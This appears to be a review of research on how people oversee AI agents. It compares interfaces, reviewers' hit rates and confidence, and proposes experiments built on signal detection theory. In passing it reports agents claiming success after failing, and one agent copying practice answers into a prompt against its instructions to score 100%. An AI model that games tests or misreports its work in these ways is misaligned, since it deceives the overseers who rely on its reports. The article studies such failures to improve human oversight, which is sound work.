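Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each design to judge three finished runs, two with wrong answers and one with a right one. The original Magentic-UI trace was always available next to the summary.

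| Design | Correct judgements on wrong answers | Correct judgements on right answers | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The percentages for wrong answers are consistent with 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each design came with its own tasks, so these differences may have arisen because the flowchart's tasks had the errors that were hardest to find. Participants could also answer that they had insufficient information. The researchers did not decide in which tasks that answer counted as correct until after the study had begun, though they did so before analysing the results.

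The specification's advantage may also have come from people spending over two minutes longer on each run with it and checking the original trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation design). One participant found the specification confusing and "mainly had to go check the whole trajectory". A summary that leads people to check the evidence may be useful for that reason, but it doesn't save them much reading.

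### When the process looks reasonable

Six participants accepted a wrong answer at least once, explaining that the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

This is understandable, since a strange process is a good reason for suspicion. Several people did find errors because the agent had skipped a step or taken a route they wouldn't have taken. But a sensible process is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. The agent that clicked 7 November chose a date, chose a time and paid, in the same order as anyone buying a museum ticket. A flowchart of its run therefore looks identical to one of a correct run, and the reviewer has to open the screenshots to see the mistake.

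A summary makes the error harder to find because it leaves out the level of detail at which the error happened. The full trace includes that detail but buries it among dozens of harmless actions. Participants ranked the full trace last for general preference, but those asked which format would best help them validate an answer ranked it first on average.

Showing evidence could also mislead people. Four participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the display contained support for it. When several screenshots supported one claim, people didn't always open all of them.

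### Requirements linked to the trace

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Under the agent's answer, a reviewer sees a short summary with citations, then the requirements, then the assumptions. Each requirement has a green check mark if the agent met it, a yellow question mark if that is unknown, or a red cross if something contradicts it. A line at the top gives the count of each mark.

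Icons next to each requirement link to the relevant text, screenshot or code. When the user selects one, the interface scrolls to the right place and highlights it in both the text and the screenshot. The user can also select a highlighted price in a screenshot to see which requirement it belongs to. While something is selected, the interface hides the other highlights to keep busy pages readable. One participant disliked this because they kept forgetting to deselect things. Another icon opens the website itself.

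Twelve new people judged four finished runs with this design and four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half of the agent's answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the designs and the tasks across participants. Participants had about five minutes per run and could check anything in a browser. The agent ran on GPT-5, a leading model at the time.

Participants judged 72.9% of the runs correctly with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new design, but they seem to have caught the same number of wrong answers with each, 13 of 24. The paper doesn't give the number of judgements behind each average, so these counts are reconstructed from its data. Each design had 48 judgements, 24 of them on wrong answers, so the percentages correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgements. With the new design, participants accepted all 24 correct answers, so their other 13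 correct judgements were rejections of wrong answers. With the ordinary trace, the confidence ratings for rejected correct answers have a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which fits two ratings, a 1 and a 2. That would mean participants accepted 22 correct answers and again rejected 13 wrong ones.

| Judgement | Ordinary trace: number, time, confidence | New design: number, time, confidence |
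|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer rejected | 13, 271 s, 3.54 | 13, 230 s, 4.23 |
| Wrong answer accepted | 11, 252 s, 3.64 | 11, 234 s, 4.82 |
| Correct answer accepted | 22, 208 s, 5.05 | 24, 211 s, 4.71 |
| Correct answer rejected | 2, 151 s, 1.50 | 0 |

Times and confidence ratings are the paper's averages, with confidence rated from 1 to 7. The reconstructed counts also reproduce the paper's overall averages for time and confidence, so the counts are very probably right.

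By this calculation, the hit rate was 54% with either design, and accuracy rose only because overseers rejected two fewer correct answers. The new design therefore did not help them avoid accepting bad results.

The new design may have saved time. When people caught a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new design and 271 with the ordinary trace. However, when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new design, averaging 4.82 compared with 3.64.

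All of these differences are very uncertain. The paper expresses them as Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples:

- For overall accuracy, g is 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94. The new design could have made people moderately worse or much better.
- For the time taken to catch a wrong answer, g is −0.65, with an interval from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes no saving at all.
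- For confidence in wrongly accepted answers, g is 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. This only just excludes zero.

The last two calculations also wrongly treat the judgements under each design as coming from different people, so even these wide intervals are approximate.

The table's confidence ratings are also worrying, if the averages can be trusted. With the ordinary trace, people were much more confident when they accepted correct answers (5.05) than when they accepted wrong ones (3.64), so an overseer could find some of her mistakes by looking again whenever she felt unsure. With the new design, the ratings were 4.71 for correct answers and 4.82 for wrong ones, so doubt no longer helped her find them.

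### Whose check mark is it?

The green check marks may be partly to blame. The researchers placed all the marks and highlights by hand, following the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed in the trace that it had met a requirement, they gave that requirement a green check mark. This was deliberate and realistic, because software that builds such a list from the trace would probably repeat the agent's mistakes. Agents often claim success after failing, so a wrong answer can have a green check mark next to every requirement.

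For the museum ticket, the requirement "Saturday 14 November" would get a check mark because the trace contains "select 14 November". Its icon might link to that line and to the screenshot from just before the click, which shows nothing wrong. If it linked to the confirmation page instead, a reviewer who opened the link would see a highlighted "7 November" next to the green check mark for the 14th, and would have a good chance of catching the error. But a column of check marks gives her little reason to open the link. One participant said, "It just seems like it's 100% confident".

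Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that requirements wrongly marked as met could have raised people's confidence, but they didn't test this. They could test it by showing one group the check marks and giving another group the same list with empty boxes to tick themselves. The second group would probably be slower, and they would have to look at something before ticking a box.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of highlighting, because the new design added highlights, requirements, assumptions, a summary and links all at once. Everyone used the highlights, and one person, who had struggled to find a small detail on a crowded screenshot in the ordinary trace, found them especially helpful. Most people ignored the short summary. But highlights might have raised the hit rate while check marks lowered it, and the overall rate of 54% would not show either effect.

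The study may have underestimated how useful the assumptions are. Six participants expected them to be more useful in everyday life than in the study, where each question had one accepted answer. For example, a Washington resident buying passes for her own family would see at once that the assumption "not a Washington resident" is wrong.

In other respects, the study conditions were probably easier than everyday use. Many participants redid the task in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two designs, and several said they wouldn't put in that much effort at home. Nine of the 12 checked things that were easy to verify, such as whether the agent had added up the prices correctly, and sometimes missed an error in another part of the run. For example, a correctly added total could still be wrong if one of the prices was an estimate.

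### Letting software pick the evidence

Marking up runs by hand is fine for an experiment, but an overseer would need software to do it. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built a system that does part of this. They first went through 96 web agent runs and labelled what a reviewer would need to trace the answer. The average run had 12 steps on five pages, but a reviewer would need only three steps on two pages. The rest was mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

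HANSEL tries to find those pages automatically:

1. A language model, GPT-5.4, receives the user's request, the agent's answer and the steps of the run grouped by page.
2. It selects the pages the agent relied on and copies out the exact text or setting to highlight, such as a price or a filter.
3. The software opens each selected page as a live website and repeats the agent's searches, filters and scrolling.
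4. It marks the selected text in red.

The reviewer can click and type in these pages. In one run, the agent searched for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park, Michigan, although the user had asked for Detroit. The reviewer can see the wrong city highlighted at the top of the page, change it, and keep the agent's other filters.

The researchers had also chosen 80.2% of the pages HANSEL selected. HANSEL found 86.3% of the pages they had chosen, missing about 29 of 211 (calculated from the published totals). Of the 532 pieces of text it highlighted, 84% were visible on the page and relevant. In some of the others, the model had treated reasoning as something on the page, which is a bad mistake in a tool meant for checking that reasoning.

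These scores measure how well HANSEL finds the path to the agent's answer, whether or not the answer is right. The language model's instructions explicitly allow evidence that doesn't establish that the answer is correct, and they exclude abandoned searches. Suppose an agent opens the aquarium's official price page, gives up on it and uses a travel blog instead. HANSEL would show the blog and could leave out the official page, even though the reviewer would learn more from seeing both.

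Fourteen people tested HANSEL on eight questions, four of which the agent had answered wrongly. They alternated between HANSEL and a chat-style interface with links to the agent's sources, and both interfaces offered the full trace. Participants had to submit the right answer themselves, so when the agent was wrong, they got credit only if they noticed and fixed the error.

Participants submitted the right answer in 42 of 56 cases (75.0%) with the links and 46 of 56 (82.1%) with HANSEL, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.29). When the agent was wrong, they did so in 17 of 28 cases with the links and 19 of 28 with HANSEL. The gain in speed was clearer, as correct answers took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL instead of 168. Participants also rated the effort lower with HANSEL, and their average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7.

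So people were again faster and more confident, with little sign that they caught more errors. The higher confidence may be less of a problem here, because Zhang and colleagues report it for all answers together, not separately for wrong ones. But they observed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct, which is much the same shortcut as accepting a process because it looks reasonable.

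Ten participants said the highlights led them to the relevant part of the page. One found red marks hardly stood out on Reddit, where much of the page is already red.

A live page is also a poor record of what the agent saw. If the woman reopens the museum's calendar a week later, she sees the availability at that point. All eight questions in the study were lookups, and repeating a search does no harm, but software that repeated every click of her agent's run could buy a second ticket. Screenshots are therefore a better way for her to review purchases.

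### Looking something up

One study, *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), did find a clear gain in accuracy, but on a different task. It presents an interface for people who run several long jobs at once. The interface draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. For each agent, it also shows files, terminal output, a chart of how the agent spent its time, and a feed that separates its reasoning from its actions.

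Eight people each reviewed two finished runs, one in AgentGUI and the other in the standard dashboard of Hermes, the agent software that had produced the runs. They answered 14 or 15 questions per run, such as how long a stage took or which files the agent had written. The quiz included directions on where in the interface to look. The agents had trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for medical questions. They worked through code and files, so the study is indirect evidence about agents that click.

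Accuracy rose from 80% with the dashboard to 93% with AgentGUI (p = 0.031), and the average time per question fell from 145 to 90 seconds (p = 0.023). Zhao and colleagues point out that a low score of 50% with the dashboard affected the accuracy difference. If that was one person's score, the other seven averaged about 84%, which narrows the gap somewhat.

Finding a fact is easier than detecting an error because people already know what to look for. Someone asked "Which date did the agent book?" can open the confirmation page and read "7 November". An overseer has to think of that question herself, along with questions about the price, the number of tickets and any extras, and usually all the answers will be fine. Better navigation helps her once she suspects an error. This fits the third Magentic-UI study, where people seemed to find errors faster but didn't find more of them.

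AgentGUI also includes an automatic manager that could help with the questions. It breaks the task into criteria and judges each one using evidence from the transcript and the agent's files. If something is missing, it sends the agent back to work. Because it checks the files, it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of its work, as the green check marks did. In a test with 15 required files, one such audit raised a small model's completion rate from 44% to 78%. However, the test checked only whether the files existed, so a file with the wrong contents would have passed.

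The runs in the AgentGUI study would work well for testing whether people catch errors. In one run, the agent was supposed to write a general prompt but copied the answers to the practice questions into the prompt, which its instructions forbade. The prompt scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on new ones. Researchers could show people this run, without telling them where to look, and ask whether they would accept the result.

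## Measuring whether oversight works

Asking people whether they would accept a faulty result tests detection directly. Researchers often also measure where an overseer looks, what she does, how confident she is, and whether she detects and corrects the problem. Good scores on the first three don't guarantee a good score on the fourth. In the museum run, an overseer could look at the calendar, rewind the recording twice, rate her confidence at 5 out of 5 and still approve a ticket for the wrong date, 7 November.

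*Looks Fine to Me*, a study from October 2026, measured all four in the same 36 people. Participants read and tested code that an agent had written, rather than watching a recording. The results are therefore indirect evidence about computer-use agents, as are those of the other new experiments in this section.

### What 36 programmers missed

The participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that merges overlapping class times. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a silent error, meaning that the code passed a set of automatic checks but broke a requirement. In the last two it failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants could edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before moving on, but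 the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants recognised 32 of the 71 silent errors with usable results, a hit rate of about 45%. They fixed 28 of the 71, or 39%, and the paper's other comparisons count the four they recognised but didn't fix as misses. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, which is unsurprising because the failed checks described the problem and blocked the next task.

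People fixed some errors far more often than others. Nine of 12 people fixed the error in a billing task, but only one of 12 fixed the error in the class-times task, where the code merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. The 39% average therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven advanced. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. If the same holds for on-screen work, knowing the task, such as which Saturday the visitor wants, helps a reviewer more than knowing the agent well.

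Participants also fixed more silent errors as they went on, from 10 of 36 in the first three tasks to 18 of 35 in the last three. Between the two sets, they saw how their first solutions had done, and one said the results made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Everyone got this feedback, so part of the improvement may have come from practice instead.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is from six people. Together the two groups make 13 fixes out of 35, or 37%, but the paper's overall rate for silent errors that followed a visible failure is 40%, which would require 14. The researchers treat the result as suggestive.

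### Tests that couldn't find the error

Participants seldom accepted the code without looking into it. In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent errors, they did something beyond the required checks.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that had gone wrong | 5 |
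| Produced evidence of the error but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the error in another way | 2 |

The billing task shows how someone can run tests without gathering any evidence about the error. The function had to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds as well. If a participant enters a charge of €30 and a cancelled charge of €20, the program correctly returns €30. She could try 50 other combinations of charges and cancellations and get the right answer every time, because only a refund exposes the error. With a charge of €30 and a refund of €30, the program returns €30 when it should return zero.

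A test provides evidence about an error only if the error would change the test's result. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. That can work, but an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may write tests based on the same misunderstanding.

Someone reviewing the museum purchase could make a similar effort by opening the receipt, confirming the payment, counting the tickets and checking the price. These checks would give the same results whether the tickets were for 7 November or the 14th, so a study that counted her actions would record a careful review even if she had missed a wrong date.

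### Confidence, time and eye movements

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether an error remained. In 34 of the 43 tasks in which a silent error remained, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the error and 4.12 when they hadn't. Seeing their results didn't noticeably improve their judgement in the second round. In the third Magentic-UI study, participants were similarly more confident without being better at detecting errors.

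Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. Sixteen participants fixed one silent error and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the error. People who generally gave themselves high ratings didn't measurably check more than others.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on the rest. They were not typing for 62% of the time on the tasks they fixed, compared with about 43% on the others. The researchers suggest that people may have been reading and thinking during the pauses. But repairing an error also takes time, and participants may have spent some pauses waiting for the agent to rewrite the code. Measuring only the time until a participant recognised the error would give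 a better estimate of how long they spent checking.

The eye-tracking results show how gaze data can mislead. Across all participants, people made 147 fixations a minute in tasks where they fixed the error and 167 where they didn't. But the 16 people who fixed one error and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute in the task where they succeeded. The overall difference therefore probably reflects which people tended to fix errors, not how their eyes moved when they found one. It doesn't show that slower, steadier reading helps. These measures also describe only how often and how far the eyes moved, not whether a participant looked at the faulty line.

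Heart and breathing data from a smartwatch were no more helpful. They didn't reliably distinguish fixed errors from missed ones, or correct code from faulty code. They mostly showed people becoming calmer as the session went on.

### Sensitivity and readiness to reject

A hit rate can mislead too, because an overseer can raise it just by rejecting more runs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, familiar from the research on vigilance and rare targets, to separate an overseer's sensitivity to errors from her readiness to report them. The formula for sensitivity is:

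d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into the point on the bell-shaped normal curve that has that share of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area is to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. z(10%) is −1.28 because 10% of the area is to the left of the point 1.28 standard deviations below the middle. If an overseer rejects sound and faulty runs equally often, the two z values are equal, so their difference, d′, is 0.

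Consider two overseers:

| | First overseer | Second overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 33% |
| z(hit rate) | 0 | 0.84 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.28 | −0.44 |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.28 |

The second overseer catches more errors because she rejects more runs, but she is no better at telling faulty runs from sound ones. If the first overseer became equally willing to reject runs, the theory predicts that her two rates would match the second overseer's.

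The share of correct judgements doesn't reveal this. Suppose each overseer reviews 100 runs. If 20 are faulty, the first judges 82 correctly and the second about 70. If 50 are faulty, the first judges 70 correctly and the second 73 or 74. Which overseer is more accurate therefore depends on how many runs are faulty, although neither has changed how she works. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar criticism of studies that report only accuracy and how often people agree with the AI.

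Two overseers with the same d′ may not be equally useful. If 20 of 100 runs are faulty, the second overseer catches six more errors than the first but needlessly rejects about 18 more sound runs. The extra rejections are worthwhile if a missed error does more harm than three needless rejections, as it might with large bank transfers.

To calculate d′, researchers need sound runs as well as faulty ones. With only faulty runs, the second overseer would look better, at 80% against 50%. The Operator study had this problem because every website contained a dark pattern, so supervisors may just have stopped the agent more readily. *Looks Fine to Me* included 72 tasks with correct code but doesn't report a false-alarm rate for them. The omission matters less than it would in a study of yes-or-no verdicts, because participants can't fix an error just by being suspicious. Still, we don't know how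 often wary participants broke correct code.

An experiment with AI models as overseers shows that false alarms can rise sharply while the hit rate stays high. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked them. The models together rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations, however detailed the account was. But as the accounts became more detailed, the most affected model went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to rejecting 96%. Such a model would score almost perfectly on a test with only bad recommendations, even though it would be nearly useless in practice.

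When the customer reviews given as evidence didn't name the restaurant, about 60% of the false alarms included the complaint that the model couldn't match reviews to restaurants. Adding the names greatly reduced the false alarms but didn't eliminate them. People may react differently to detailed accounts. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies sometimes accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable.

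d′ also has limits. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that it is fully independent of readiness to reject only if the evidence for sound and faulty runs follows two normal curves of equal width. Yes-or-no verdicts can't show whether this is true, but graded answers can. If overseers also say how sure they are, researchers can work out the hit and false-alarm rates for each level of certainty and see how the two rise together. So confidence ratings are worth collecting even if they don't warn of missed errors.

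z is also infinite for a rate of 0% or 100%. A common remedy is to add 0.5 each to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the counts of faulty and sound runs. In small studies, d′ then depends heavily on a few judgements. This method gives a d′ of about 1.4 for the ordinary trace and 2.2 for the new design when applied to the reconstructed counts from the third Magentic-UI study, but the whole difference comes from two needless rejections.

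### An experiment on highlights alone

None of the agent studies described so far isolates how highlights affect whether people catch errors. The closest model for such an experiment comes from medical imaging. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, trained students to search mammograms for cancers. Each student saw 1,000 images in about two hours, and 100 of them contained a cancer. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of those 100 images, marked the wrong place in 20 and was absent in the other 20. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

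Students missed many more cancers when the box was absent or in the wrong place. On average, they missed 26% of cancers when the boxes appeared automatically and 32% when they could choose whether to see them. Given the choice, they viewed the boxes for only about a third of the images. But their false-alarm rate was 30% with automatic boxes and 17% with optional ones, and their overall ability to distinguish images with cancer from those without (d′) did not differ between the two conditions. If Kunar had measured only misses, the automatic boxes would have looked better.

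An experiment with agents could use recordings of purchases and bookings. For each one, the participant reads the user's instruction, watches the recording and accepts or rejects the result. A session could include 120 recordings of 45 seconds each, which would take about two hours with the decisions. Six of the recordings, or 5%, would contain a silent error such as a wrong date or an unwanted extra. Participants wouldn't learn during the session whether they were right. The researchers would divide them at random into three groups, which would all watch the same recordings:

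1. The first group sees no cues.
2. The second sees accurate cues, with an outline around every important choice on the page, including any box the agent left ticked.
3. The third sees the same cues with gaps. Two of the six errors have no outline, and a third of the outlines in sound runs are missing too.

The outlines must also appear in runs without errors, or participants could tell that a run contains an error just from seeing outlines. They must have no captions, check marks or extra pauses, so that highlighting is the only difference between the groups. The two errors without an outline should vary between participants, because some errors are much harder to spot than others.

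A rejection would count as a hit only if the participant named the actual error. Chen and colleagues tracked whether their AI overseers did this, so that a model that rejected everything wouldn't get credit for finding the errors. The time to intervention would run from the moment the error appeared on the screen until the participant stopped the recording. This time exists only for errors that participants caught, so a group that caught more of the difficult ones could look slower. The researchers could avoid this by also counting how many errors each group caught within, say, five seconds. Participants would rate their confidence after every verdict, and the researchers would compare the ratings separately for correct and incorrect verdicts.

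Each comparison would answer a different question:

| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| No cues and accurate cues | Whether highlights help when they cover every error |
| Accurate cues and cues with gaps, on errors marked in both | Whether people make less use of marks that are incomplete |
| No cues and cues with gaps, on unmarked errors | Whether marks draw attention away from the rest of the page |
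| No cues and cues with gaps, on all errors | Whether imperfect highlights do more good than harm |

In the first comparison, a higher hit rate with the same false-alarm rate would mean that highlights help people tell faulty runs from sound ones. If both rates rose and d′ stayed the same, the highlights would only have made people more willing to reject runs. If neither rate changed but people stopped faulty runs sooner, the highlights would save time, which could still prevent a payment in a live view. If people became more confident about the faulty runs they accepted, the highlights would have made their mistakes harder to find.

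Unmarked errors need a separate analysis because the overall catch rate can rise even when people catch fewer of them. For example, people without cues might catch 50% of all errors, while people whose cues mark about two-thirds of the errors catch 70% of the marked ones but only 20% of the unmarked ones. The second group would still catch more errors overall (53%).

An experiment with rare errors needs many participants. Researchers would need roughly 170 judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the hit rate from 50% to 35%. With two unmarked errors per person, the third group alone would need about 85 people, and somewhat more because two judgements by the same person aren't independent. The comparison of four oversight strategies for computer-use agents had 48 people in total. Making half of the recordings faulty would reduce the number of participants needed,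 but the hit rates would probably be too high because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

A fourth group could watch each recording without cues, give a verdict, then watch it again with outlines and revise the verdict if they wished. In Kunar's second experiment, 20 students searched mammograms both this way and with the boxes visible from the start. They missed fewer cancers when the boxes appeared only on the second look, and they didn't raise more false alarms. With recordings, this method would nearly double the viewing time. People may also search less carefully the first time if they know that marks will follow, as an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues found.

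*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments as ways to test for the human oversight that the European AI Act requires for high-risk systems. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether overseers notice errors and press it requires an experiment. Experiments take expertise, their results may not apply to other kinds of work, and they may need repeating when the AI system or the staff changes. An organisation that already reviews recordings could start smaller by planting known errors in copies of old runs, mixing those copies with sound runs, and recording its reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates.
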